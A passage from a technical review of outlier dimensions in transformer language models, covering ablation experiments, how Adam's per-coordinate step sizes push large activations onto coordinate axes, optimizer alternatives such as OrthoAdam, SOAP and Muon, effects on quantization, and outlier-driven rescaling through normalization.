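| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 8,317 | 13,320 | 655 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 | 710 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 | 85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 | 79 |
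| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 | 96 |

In the first five models, removing the outliers made predictions more varied and less accurate. Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. With only the outliers left, Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

The last three models do not fit the account. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers' contributions to the scores of the words they favor add up to nearly zero, and removing the outliers barely reduces accuracy. Removing them from StableLM-2-12B lowers accuracy by 19 points, but the model's predictions become less varied.

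The usual problem with zeroing does not affect the conclusion about the first five models. The final vector multiplies the unembedding matrix directly, so the ablation appears to come after the last normalization layer and should not rescale anything. The split of the scores does not depend on ablation. Macocco and colleagues also claim only that the outliers act as a nearly constant term. If that is right, replacing the outliers with their means should preserve most of the preference for common words.

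Puccetti and colleagues had found the opposite effect in BERT, which predicted more common words after they removed its outliers. Macocco and colleagues point to differences in the models and in how outliers were defined. Where the outliers are removed probably matters too. Removing them from every layer of BERT disrupts attention, and a model that can no longer use the context does best by predicting common words. Removal after the last layer takes away only their direct effect on the scores.

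A model can favor common words without relying on outlier dimensions. After 500 of its 143,000 training steps, Pythia-12B already overpredicted words such as "the" and "and", though it had only one outlier and removing it did not affect accuracy. The model had 22 outliers by step 3,000, and by step 5,000 removing its outliers lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The preference for common words evidently came first, and the outliers later began to produce it.

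Newer work offers partial support. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) filtered out a small part of the unembedding matrix's spectrum in Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Llama-3.1 models. The scores of frequent tokens changed far more than those of rare or random ones. This confirms that a few directions are especially linked to common words, but those directions need not be coordinate axes.

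### Removal tests on newer models

In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) zeroed one coordinate at a time in every layer of two recent models and measured accuracy on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Removing the most damaging coordinate for each subject reduced Qwen3-8B's average accuracy from 73.3 to 22.0 percent, no better than guessing, and Gemma-2-2B's from 56.5 to 42.0 percent. Choosing the worst coordinate separately for each subject exaggerates the effect somewhat, but removing the hundredth-worst coordinate in Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, so current models also depend heavily on a few coordinates.

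Roh and colleagues argue that the critical coordinates detect meaningful properties of the text. In Gemma-2-2B, coordinate 2106 is highest on terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation", and coordinate 1046 is highest on numbers and mathematical symbols. The tokens on which coordinate 334 is highest depend on the topic. In biology questions, 84 of the top 100 were biological terms, and in mathematics questions, 53 of the top 100 were mathematical terms.

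These patterns are suggestive, but the ablation does not show that losing them causes the model to fail. In Roh and colleagues' published example, coordinate 334 averages 147 on the word "biology" and 2,048 on the start-of-text token. Zeroing the coordinate also removes what looks like a massive activation, and that removal alone can cripple a model. A better test would keep the coordinate's usual value on the first token and replace its values on the other tokens with their mean. If accuracy on biology questions still fell, the variation among those tokens would matter.

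Tests of single coordinates can also miss a dependence that several components share. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest sets of "critical neurons" whose removal caused collapse. They found sets of 3 to 45 neurons, mostly in the output matrices of feed-forward blocks. These neurons are not whole coordinates of the stream, but the result is relevant to how we test coordinates. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing any one of four critical neurons raised perplexity from 13.5 to at most 13.7, while removing all four raised it to about 387,000. The results were almost the same at higher numerical precision, which rules out rounding errors. But Qin and colleagues too removed components by setting them to zero, so the collapse could still come from the loss of a constant.

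Outlier dimensions are not purely constant, so mean ablation would be a meaningful test for them. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) measured the variance left after subtracting each coordinate's mean. The coordinate with the most variance held about 9 percent of the total on average, ranging from 1 to 17 percent across models. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, an equal share would be 0.02 percent.

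Some of this variation may matter mainly through normalization. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) predicts how the average stream vector changes from layer to layer. Because outliers dominate the normalization scale, a small error in predicting one of them disturbs every other coordinate at the next step. The paper therefore treats the outliers as a nuisance and fixes them at their average values over a body of text. This is similar to mean ablation, but it tests a simplified prediction of the stream and does not show how well the language model itself would perform.

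## How Adam favors the coordinate axes

Different coordinates become outliers in different training runs, but the large values nearly always lie along coordinate axes. Rotated copies of a model are nearly equivalent under the architecture, so most of this alignment must come from training. The leading candidate is Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, which gives every weight its own step size. Experiments that change the optimizer support this explanation, although in some of them outliers still appear after Adam's bias toward the axes is removed.

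### Two update rules under rotation

An optimizer is the rule by which training changes the weights. It starts from the gradient g, which lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights θ against the gradient, scaled by a learning rate η:

θ ← θ − η · g

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient, and divides one by the root of the other:

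m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

Adam applies the squaring, the root and the division to each weight separately, so a weight whose gradients are usually tiny can take steps as large as one whose gradients are usually huge. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) still treats AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, as the reference point for newer methods.

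*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes et al., 2024) proves that SGD commutes with rotation. Suppose we rotate the weights θ to Rθ and redefine the loss so that the rotated weights have the same loss as the originals. By the chain rule, the gradient g becomes Rg. An SGD step with learning rate η then gives Rθ − ηRg = R(θ − ηg), which is the original result rotated by R. The same holds with momentum, a running average of past gradients, because averaging rotated gradients gives the rotated average. The argument fails for Adam because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and the squares of the entries of Rg are not generally R times the squares of the entries of g.

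If the gradient g is (3, 1), Adam's first step is (1, 1), ignoring ε, the learning rate and the minus sign. Adam corrects its averages for having started at zero, so on the first step m equals g and v equals g², and each entry of g is divided by its own magnitude. If we first rotate the gradient by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam's step is again (1, 1). Rotating that step back gives (1.41, 0), which points in a different direction from the step without rotation. (It lies on an axis only because of the numbers chosen here.) SGD steps along (3, 1) with or without the rotation.

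Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't affect Adam, because squaring removes signs and treats every position alike. Adam could therefore explain why outliers lie on axes, but not why they lie on particular ones.

Singh also gives a test for other optimizers. Let G be the gradient of a weight matrix, and consider update rules that use only the current gradient. Such a rule commutes with every rotation Q applied from the right exactly when its update has the form H(GGᵀ) · G, where the matrix H depends only on GGᵀ. This form is sufficient because replacing G with GQ leaves H unchanged, since GQ(GQ)ᵀ = GQQᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ, so the update becomes H(GGᵀ) · GQ. SGD has this form with a constant H. Singh shows that SGD with momentum, Shampoo, Muon and a version of Adam with one step size shared by all weights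 also commute with rotation, while ordinary Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not. The preference for the coordinate axes therefore comes from adapting the step size separately for each coordinate, not from adaptive step sizes in general.

Singh trained two copies of a transformer that initially differed only by rotations of the queries and keys, which cancel inside each attention head. The same algebra applies to matrices that read from the residual stream. Under SGD or the shared-step version of Adam, the two copies remained the same function. Under standard Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56 percent in relative size. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) reports a similar sensitivity in a simple classification problem. After even a small rotation of the data, Adam-style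 training found a boundary further from the ideal one than gradient descent did.

### Ruling out normalization and rounding

In March 2023, Elhage and colleagues attributed the basis alignment to Adam by ruling out other causes in their 200-million-parameter model. They first tested LayerNorm, which depends on the axes, by replacing it with an RMSNorm that has one learned scale for all coordinates. The new models predicted text equally well, and their activations had tails as heavy as before or slightly heavier.

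The next candidate was rounding. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small one's digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a model might therefore benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated all the weights of a trained model with the single-scale normalization. If the model depended on its axes for precision, its loss should have risen noticeably from the baseline of about 3.02 (a perplexity of about 20). The loss rose on average, but by far less than the difference between two random seeds.

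Rounding might still matter during training, when gradients span many orders of magnitude. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. One model applied the same rotation at every write to the stream and reversed it at every read. The other used a different rotation for each read and write. Both models learned as well as the baseline, and the kurtosis in their streams was almost exactly 3.

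Elhage and colleagues then looked at the vectors just before the feed-forward blocks, after the rotation had been undone. With the shared rotation, these vectors had tails as heavy as the baseline's. With independent rotations, only small tails remained, mostly in early layers. They concluded that the alignment arises from computation in the blocks, and that the layers somehow "collude" by working in the same basis.

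The shared rotation tests little besides whether the outliers depend on rounding in the residual stream. With exact arithmetic and single-scale normalization, the blocks in that model receive the same vectors as in an ordinary one, because every rotation cancels before the vectors reach them. The only difference is the axes in which the stream stores its running sum. The outliers still appeared, so they don't depend on how the stream rounds.

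The independent rotations are better evidence about Adam. Random starting weights normally have no preferred direction, so with SGD these rotations would not affect training on average, and the blocks would develop the same structure in rotated form. But the outliers nearly vanished, so something in the actual training process must respond to the axes. Adam is the obvious candidate. After excluding the others, Elhage and colleagues called it the strongest basis-dependent operation they knew of. They did not claim a conclusive answer, allowed that an unidentified mechanism might be responsible, and left further experiments to others.

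### Training with SGD instead

The LessWrong post that reproduced outlier dimensions in a 12-million-parameter model compared optimizers directly by training the same model on simple synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Both runs ended at the same loss, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps.

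Their result shows that a small model can reach that loss without outliers, and they consider it settled that Adam causes the outliers. But replacing Adam with SGD removes all adaptive step sizes, not only those that depend on the axes, and the SGD model also trained for much longer. A more specific test would keep Adam's method and change only the axes it uses.

### Rotating the gradients inside Adam

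Kaul and colleagues built an optimizer called OrthoAdam to run such a test. At the start, it draws a random orthogonal matrix Q for each set of weights and keeps Q fixed. Each training step works as follows.

1. Compute the gradient g as usual, and rotate it to get Qg.
2. Update Adam's two running averages, m and v, with the rotated gradient.
3. Compute Adam's step, m / (√v + ε), from these averages.
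4. Multiply the step by Qᵀ to rotate it back, and apply it to the original weights.

The model itself contains no rotation. Only the axes along which Adam measures and rescales gradients have changed.

Kaul and colleagues combined OrthoAdam with a modified softmax, which they call softmax-1:

softmax-1(xᵢ) = exp(xᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

The extra 1 acts like another token whose score is always zero and whose value vector is all zeros. If a head gives ten tokens scores of −5 each, its attention weights add up to 0.06, so the head can output almost nothing. In two otherwise identical GPT-2 models, softmax-1 cut the share of attention on the first token from 46 to 4 percent.

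The next table gives mean kurtosis for 130-million-parameter models with each change and with both. All of them use normalization with a single scale.

| Model | Change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 515 | 142 |
| GPT-2 | Softmax-1 | 175 | 144 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | 446 | 20 |
| GPT-2 | Both | 10 | 7 |
| Llama 2 design | None | 435 | 170 |
| Llama 2 design | Softmax-1 | 208 | 181 |
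| Llama 2 design | OrthoAdam | 436 | 170 |
| Llama 2 design | Both | 4 | 7 |

In GPT-2, the two changes affect different tokens. OrthoAdam removes most of the kurtosis on ordinary tokens, where outlier dimensions appear, but does little for the first token, where massive activations appear. Softmax-1 does the opposite. Kaul and colleagues infer that first-token attention and outlier activations are unrelated problems that need separate solutions. The Llama results complicate this inference. OrthoAdam alone had no effect there, but adding it to softmax-1 reduced the kurtosis of ordinary tokens from 181 to 7, so attention evidently has some influence in that design on whether the optimizer's axes matter.

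With both changes, a 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 had a kurtosis of about 3 on all tokens and a perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the ordinary version. Its activations were still large, and the biggest value on each ordinary token averaged 132, but the other coordinates had grown too, so no coordinate stood out. When Kaul and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits with a basic method, the changed model's perplexity rose to 13.6, while the ordinary model's rose to 3,578.

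### What OrthoAdam does not fix

Kaul and colleagues also changed one component at a time in a 130-million-parameter GPT-2, which they trained for less time. The table shows the versions without biases in the linear layers and with standard position vectors.

| Normalization | Optimizer | Softmax-1 | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | Adam | No | 26.9 | 263.7 | 1,104 |
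| LayerNorm | Adam | Yes | 26.5 | 244.7 | 649 |
| RMSNorm, separate gains | Adam | Yes | 26.6 | 230.4 | 629 |
| RMSNorm, one scale | Adam | Yes | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432 |
| RMSNorm, one scale | RMSProp | Yes | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302 |
| RMSNorm, one scale | SGD with momentum | Yes | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| RMSNorm, one scale | SGD without momentum | Yes | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |
| RMSNorm, one scale | OrthoAdam | Yes | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |
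| RMSNorm, one scale | OrthoAdam | No | 27.3 | 323.0 | 726 |
| RMSNorm, separate gains | OrthoAdam | Yes | 26.7 | 380.9 | 737 |
| LayerNorm | OrthoAdam | Yes | 26.6 | 188.4 | 515 |

The cleanest comparison is between Adam and OrthoAdam when normalization has one scale and attention uses softmax-1. Only the optimizer's axes differ, and switching to OrthoAdam lowers kurtosis from 140 to 3 with almost no change in perplexity. RMSProp, which tracks squared gradients but has no momentum, also produces outliers, so per-weight division is enough to produce them without momentum. The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, so their perplexities are not comparable with the rest of the table. Even with the extra training, SGD without momentum predicted much worse.

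The last three rows are harder to reconcile with the claim that Adam is the main cause. OrthoAdam leaves kurtosis between 188 and 381 if the model keeps ordinary softmax or separate gains. With separate gains in RMSNorm, kurtosis is higher with OrthoAdam (381) than with Adam (230).

With ordinary softmax, massive activations probably account for much of the 323. In the earlier table, OrthoAdam alone left the longer-trained GPT-2 of the same size with a kurtosis of 446 on the first token but only 20 on the others. With separate gains, the architecture itself keeps the coordinate axes special, even when Adam works in rotated axes.

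These rows are consistent with either Adam or the separate gains being enough to produce outliers. Elhage and colleagues still saw outliers when they removed the separate gains and kept Adam, as did Kaul and colleagues when they rotated Adam's axes and kept the gains. However, the numbers appear to come from single training runs, so the difference between 230 and 381 may be partly due to chance.

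### Learning rate, epsilon and learned rotations

He and colleagues changed Adam more gradually. Lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers in 130-million-parameter models without slowing training.

Raising ε also helped. When ε is much larger than √v, Adam's step is approximately m/ε, the same multiple of momentum for every weight, so Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. Raising ε from the usual 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ makes steps about 11 times smaller for a weight with √v = 10⁻⁶, but only 1 percent smaller for a weight with √v = 10⁻³. The higher ε reduced peak kurtosis from over 600 to below 10 in a standard 7-billion-parameter model, but slowed training significantly.

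He and colleagues also tested optimizers that rotate the gradient to learned axes instead of random ones. Shampoo keeps running averages of GGᵀ and GᵀG, which record how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together. The eigenvectors of these averages are the learned axes. SOAP rotates the gradient to those axes, runs AdamW there and rotates the step back. If we rotate the residual stream, the eigenvectors rotate with the gradient, so AdamW still receives the same input. In 130-million-parameter models, running either AdamW or Adafactor in Shampoo's axes greatly reduced outliers. Since Adafactor and AdamW scale their steps differently, the benefit seems to come from the change of axes.

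The table shows how these choices affected quantization in a 125-million-parameter model with standard LayerNorm before each block. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the SOAP model returns to the smaller ε. The kurtosis values use He and colleagues' definition, which has a minimum of 1. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

| Training | Kurtosis | Perplexity, full precision | Perplexity, 8-bit |
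|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, default settings | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 ± 50.1 |
| Dropout removed | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 ± 25.0 |
| Learning rate raised from 0.0004 to 0.001 | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 ± 10.7 |
| ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 ± 87.5 |
| SOAP instead of AdamW | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 ± 0.12 |

SOAP gave the best predictions at full precision and was the only choice here that kept the quantized model usable. He et al. lowered kurtosis further, to 1.2, by combining SOAP with their own block design, which has no standard normalization layers. But kurtosis is a poor guide to how well the AdamW models quantize. Raising ε lowered it from 61.4 to 43.6, while 8-bit perplexity rose from 59 to 216.

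SOAP did well even though this model kept ordinary softmax and LayerNorm's separate gains, the conditions under which OrthoAdam left many outliers. SOAP's learned axes might do more than OrthoAdam's random ones, perhaps because they also change how fast the largest directions in a weight matrix grow. The two studies also differ in training data, settings and definition of kurtosis, so comparing both optimizers on the same model would be more informative.

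### Muon

Muon, a newer optimizer, operates on the whole matrix instead of scaling each weight separately. We can write any momentum matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains their strengths, called singular values. Muon sets all nonzero strengths to 1 and uses UVᵀ as its step. Rotating the matrix on either side rotates U or V, and the step rotates with it. For a matrix with the single row (3, 1), the step is (0.95, 0.32), which still points along the gradient.

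*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee et al., 2025) used Muon to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The model's excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,819 for standard training. When quantized to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, versus 26.5 for an Adam-trained model. The method also replaces separate gains with one scale and adds a learned matrix after the embeddings to spread out large values, so these numbers do not isolate the optimizer's effect.

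Their research group, dmis-lab, also released models trained on only 100 billion tokens, which help separate the effects of the changes. Muon alone reduced excess kurtosis by 80 percent, from 1,819 to 361, but strong outliers remained, and the average 4-bit score was no better than Adam's (26.3 compared with 26.8). The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) also concludes that Muon is insufficient by itself. These results agree with Kaul and colleagues' finding that an optimizer without preferred axes does not prevent outliers if the architecture keeps its separate gains.

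Xu notes that practical Muon setups often use AdamW for embeddings, gains and other special weights. A model described as "Muon-trained" may therefore still have per-coordinate scaling where it connects to the residual stream. The dmis-lab model used Muon without Adam, so this explanation does not apply to it.

### Do fewer outliers mean better quantization?

People who argue for changing the optimizer often assume that a model with fewer outliers will lose less accuracy when rounded to fewer bits. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, tested this with six optimizers, including PSGD and Scion, two more alternatives to Adam. They trained models of the same size to the same validation loss, then rounded weights and activations to 4 bits. They did not train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with every optimizer. The table gives average accuracy after rounding on three multiple-choice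 benchmarks, in percent.

| Optimizer | 125M parameters | 760M parameters | 1.5B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 45.2 | 59.2 | 62.5 |
| Muon | 45.2 | 50.0 | 47.8 |
| PSGD | 47.4 | 52.1 | – |
| Scion | 46.0 | 53.7 | – |
| Shampoo | 45.7 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| SOAP | 46.4 | 46.2 | – |

Across optimizers in the 760-million-parameter models, neither the max-to-median ratio nor kurtosis predicted accuracy after rounding. Muon consistently gave the lowest ratio, yet it lost far more accuracy than AdamW in the larger models. Shampoo gave the highest ratio and retained the most accuracy.

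Vlassis and colleagues explain the mismatch by splitting the error at each layer into the part inherited from earlier layers, the part introduced by the layer's own rounding, and a term for how the two interact. An outlier measure at one layer can only indicate the new rounding error, not whether later layers amplify or shrink the error they inherit. Their alternative measure, the relative error in the activations at the end of the network, correlates strongly with accuracy. This is not very surprising, because the measure is computed from the quantized model and so captures the damage directly.

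The result is also limited because they measured outliers at the output of the last block. He and colleagues had found that the vectors entering the unembedding matrix have similar kurtosis even in models that differ greatly in earlier layers. A low ratio at the end of a Muon model therefore does not rule out larger outliers in its middle layers, and Shampoo's high ratio does not contradict the finding that its axes reduce outliers elsewhere.

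Model size may explain why the two studies reach opposite conclusions about SOAP. At 125 million parameters, SOAP beats AdamW after rounding in both studies. By 760 million, it is the worst of the six optimizers. The evidence so far suggests that removing extreme outliers can prevent a collapse, as Kaul, Park and their colleagues found. It also suggests that we can't use a lower outlier score to predict which of two optimizers will produce the better quantized model.

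### Why some rotations slow Adam

Maes and colleagues found that Adam trains more slowly when it works in randomly rotated axes. With one rotation over all the weights, training was 16 percent slower for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and 96 percent slower for a small image-recognition transformer. But the rotated models of Elhage and colleagues trained normally.

The difference probably comes from which weights the rotation mixes. Maes and colleagues tried four kinds of rotation. Mixing only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no harm and slightly helped GPT-2. Mixing the weights that leave the same neuron slowed training somewhat, mixing all the weights in a layer slowed it more, and mixing weights across the whole network slowed it most.

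A rotation of the residual stream is one of the milder kinds because it mixes only weights that belong to the same neuron. Let A be a matrix that reads from the stream, with one row for each neuron. Replacing A with ARᵀ mixes the weights within each row, which all lead into the same neuron. Let B be a matrix that writes to the stream, with one column for each neuron. Replacing B with RB mixes the weights within each column, which all leave the same neuron. Adam can therefore still use different step sizes for different layers, for attention and feed-forward blocks, and for different neurons. A global rotation, which mixes weights across the whole network, averages these differences away. Maes and colleagues found that the values of v in the trained GPT-2 were much more uniform after a global rotation.

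OrthoAdam falls between these cases because it mixes all the weights within each matrix but not across matrices. In Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2 models, using OrthoAdam alone raised perplexity slightly, from 31.9 to 32.4 with 60 million parameters and from 22.9 to 23.1 with 130 million. Elhage and colleagues might have missed a small slowdown, since they compared loss curves by eye and saw some variation early in training.

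Adam can work well in axes other than the standard ones. When Maes and colleagues rotated each layer's gradient into the axes given by its singular vectors, which they updated every 200 steps, GPT-2 trained faster than without rotation. SOAP also runs Adam in rotated axes. A set of axes is useful if it separates weights with different gradient statistics, and the standard axes are one such set.

### From unequal step sizes to outliers

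None of these experiments shows how Adam's dependence on axes produces a few enormous coordinates. Kaul and colleagues observed that the largest weights in their models were the ones that write to the outlier coordinates, so Adam must have moved those weights further than others during training, but it is not clear why.

Adam's first step does the opposite, because it changes each weight by the same amount, up to sign. The column of weights through which a neuron writes to the stream therefore changes by a vector like (1, −1, 1, 1, …), whose kurtosis is 1, below the 3 of a random direction. A step like this also reduces the loss more when the gradient is spread over many coordinates, because the reduction is approximately the learning rate η times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For a gradient of length 1, that sum is 1 if the gradient lies on a single axis and about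 28 if it is spread randomly over 1,280 coordinates.

Noise could reverse this preference later in training. Suppose the gradient along one direction averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the gradient along another is pure noise with a standard deviation of 10. If each direction has its own axis, the average Adam step along the steady one is 0.1/√0.02, or 0.71 times the learning rate. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates contain the noise, √v is about 7.1 for each, and the average step along the steady direction falls to 0.014 times the learning rate. Adam would learn a steady feature 50 times faster if the feature had its own axis. This is only a conjecture. It could help explain why features drift toward the axes, but it does not explain why so few coordinates grow so large.

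He and colleagues split the change in kurtosis at each training step into terms with different powers of the learning rate η, and found that the terms above first order drive the increase. If a coordinate has value x and a step changes it by ηδ, its square becomes x² + 2ηxδ + η²δ². The middle term can be positive or negative, but the last is never negative. Tripling the learning rate makes the last term nine times larger, which fits the strong effect of learning rate on outliers. This doesn't explain why δ would be larger in some coordinates than in others.

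*S2D* (Chavan, Lele et al., 2026) traces outliers in image models to weight matrices whose largest singular value has grown too large. In layer 9 of SigLIP2, the direction with the largest singular value supplied 88 percent of the biggest activation's magnitude, compared with 18 percent in the older and less extensively trained CLIP. However, a singular value limits only the total length of a layer's output. If the output direction were spread evenly over the coordinates, the same singular value would produce no outlier. The paper's main example also concerns feed-forward neurons, whose axes the architecture makes special, so it may not carry over to the residual stream.

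Chavan and colleagues also fine-tuned an AdamW-trained SigLIP2 model with Muon and found that large outliers remained. Muon has no preferred axes, so it should not push existing outliers off them, and the result is compatible with Adam having caused them. It also means that the origin of outliers has to be studied while they form. The model with independent rotations formed almost no outliers, so the layers must share their axes for large values to build up. Explanations based on a single weight matrix do not account for this requirement.

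## What normalization contributes and whether models need outliers

Adam's separate step sizes help explain why large values lie along coordinate axes, but not how those values benefit a model. In January 2026, Qiu and colleagues proposed that they help through normalization, an effect they call outlier-driven rescaling. When one coordinate is huge, RMSNorm shrinks all the others, which could let the model control how strongly those other coordinates affect the next block. Qiu and colleagues argue that transformers need this rescaling to train well. Other researchers see outliers as a side effect of the standard design. They have trained models with much smaller outliers, or with no normalization layers, that predict text about equally well.

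### How one coordinate rescales the others

Suppose 999 coordinates have size 1 and one outlier has size 30. The mean square is (999 + 900)/1,000 = 1.90, so the root mean square is 1.38, and normalization shrinks the ordinary coordinates to 0.73. With an outlier of 100, as in the earlier toy vector, they shrink to 0.30.

After the division, the outlier is still 22 in the first case and 30 in the second, large enough to dominate the next block's input. The learned gains prevent this. Qiu and colleagues found gains as low as 0.006 on outlier dimensions, while most gains were close to 1. A gain of 0.006 turns 30 into 0.18. In their mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, coordinate 304 was the outlier dimension, and its gain fell as low as 0.004.

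Their proof generalizes the example. Let r be the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the whole vector. After the division, the mean square of the vector is 1, of which the outlier accounts for r² and the other coordinates for 1 − r². If the largest gain is G and the outlier's gain is at most εG, then

RMS(output) ≤ G · √( (1 − r²) + ε²r² )

When ε is close to zero, the limit is G · √(1 − r²). This gives 0.73G for the outlier of 30 and 0.30G for the outlier of 100, so a larger outlier lowers the maximum size of the block's input.

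RMSNorm discards a vector's length, so a model can't strengthen a token's input to the next block by making its vector longer. An outlier restores some of this control by shrinking the token's other coordinates during normalization, but only if its size relative to them differs between tokens. If it shrank them by the same factor for every token, the next weight matrix could absorb that factor, and the outlier would be unnecessary.

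Qiu and colleagues see attention sinks as the same mechanism applied to softmax. A sink takes up most of the attention weight, which shrinks the contribution of all the other tokens, and it adds little itself because its value vector is small.

### Suppressing or replacing the outliers

To test the idea, they trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and changed the design in several ways. Some models also had input-dependent gates on their attention output.

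- Clipping caps every value in the residual stream at a fixed threshold.
- GLU replaces the SiLU function in the feed-forward block with a sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1 and therefore limits the block's output.
- PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor before normalization.
- GatedNorm multiplies each coordinate of the normalized vector y by a gate, σ(W₂ · SiLU(W₁y)), where σ is the sigmoid function. The matrix W₁ reduces y to as few as 16 numbers, so the gates add only 3.7 million parameters.
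- DynamicTanh takes the place of normalization.

| Attention | Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard | Clipping at 10 or 100 | – | Diverged |
| Standard | Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard | GLU | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Standard | DynamicTanh | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated | None | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | Clipping at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
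| Gated | Clipping at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated | GLU | 800 | 1.955 |
| Gated | PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated | GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Gated | GatedNorm and GLU | 280 | 1.948 |
| Gated | DynamicTanh | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated | DynamicTanh with a gate | 53 | 1.969 |

With standard attention, clipping at 100 or below made training diverge. With gated attention, even clipping at 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Qiu and colleagues conclude that most of the instability comes from disrupting rescaling inside attention, with a smaller contribution from outlier dimensions.

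Clipping limits a value's absolute size, while rescaling depends on its size relative to the other coordinates. A vector with ordinary coordinates of 0.1 and an outlier of 10 normalizes to the same result as one with ordinary coordinates of 1 and an outlier of 100. A model clipped at 10 can therefore still rescale if it keeps its other coordinates small, so the increase of 0.003 does not measure how much worse a model performs without outliers. A hard cap also normally blocks the gradient through any value above it, which could destabilize training by itself.

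PreAffine shows that the large values don't have to be in the stream. In one model, the learned factor applied to coordinate 1326 before normalization reached 7.19, so a value of 14 in the stream would affect normalization like a value of 100. The ordinary gain on the same coordinate was only 0.06, so the model still suppressed it after using it to rescale the others.

GatedNorm is a better test of the hypothesis because it provides another way to rescale while still allowing outliers to form. It reduced the largest activation from 2,800 to 430. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the gains stayed much closer to 1, with the most extreme at 0.73. A gate with a single number per token, which can only scale all the coordinates together, as an outlier does, reduced outlier dimensions about as much as the full gate, but the loss stayed close to the baseline. These results are good evidence that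 outliers act as a rescaling mechanism, and they suggest that the improvement in loss comes from controlling coordinates individually, which an outlier cannot do.

The GLU results are weaker evidence. GLU had a higher loss than the usual SwiGLU with standard attention (1.975 compared with 1.964) and a slightly lower loss with gates. The team attributes this pattern to SwiGLU's greater ability to produce outliers. But GLU's advantage with gates is only 0.002 to 0.003, and the table has one loss per design with no measure of variation between runs.

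They also quantized the weights and activations of three 24.6-billion-parameter models, all with gated attention, to 4 bits. Average accuracy on 11 benchmarks fell from 52.7 to 50.9 percent for the baseline, from 53.0 to 49.8 for PreAffine and from 54.8 to 53.4 for GatedNorm. PreAffine lost the most, perhaps because it moves the large values into the normalization step without eliminating them. GatedNorm's advantage over the baseline was 2.1 points before quantization and 2.5 after, so only 0.4 points of it came from greater tolerance of rounding.

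### Why DynamicTanh did well in one study and badly in another

DynamicTanh had the highest final loss in the table. It computes

DyT(x)ᵢ = gᵢ · tanh(α · xᵢ) + bᵢ

where α is one learned number for the whole layer, and gᵢ and bᵢ are a learned gain and bias for each coordinate. Since each coordinate passes through separately, an outlier cannot shrink the others. Qiu and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0043 for their baseline. The DynamicTanh model with standard attention converged only at 0.0005, the lowest of the four rates they tried. They treat the instability and high loss as evidence that training requires outlier-driven rescaling.

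In the 7-billion-parameter models that Sun and colleagues trained for their March 2026 study, DynamicTanh did slightly better than RMSNorm. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), which introduced DynamicTanh, reports similar losses for the two methods in LLaMA models trained on 200 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the loss was 1.60 with DynamicTanh and 1.59 with RMSNorm. At 70 billion, it was 1.45 with both.

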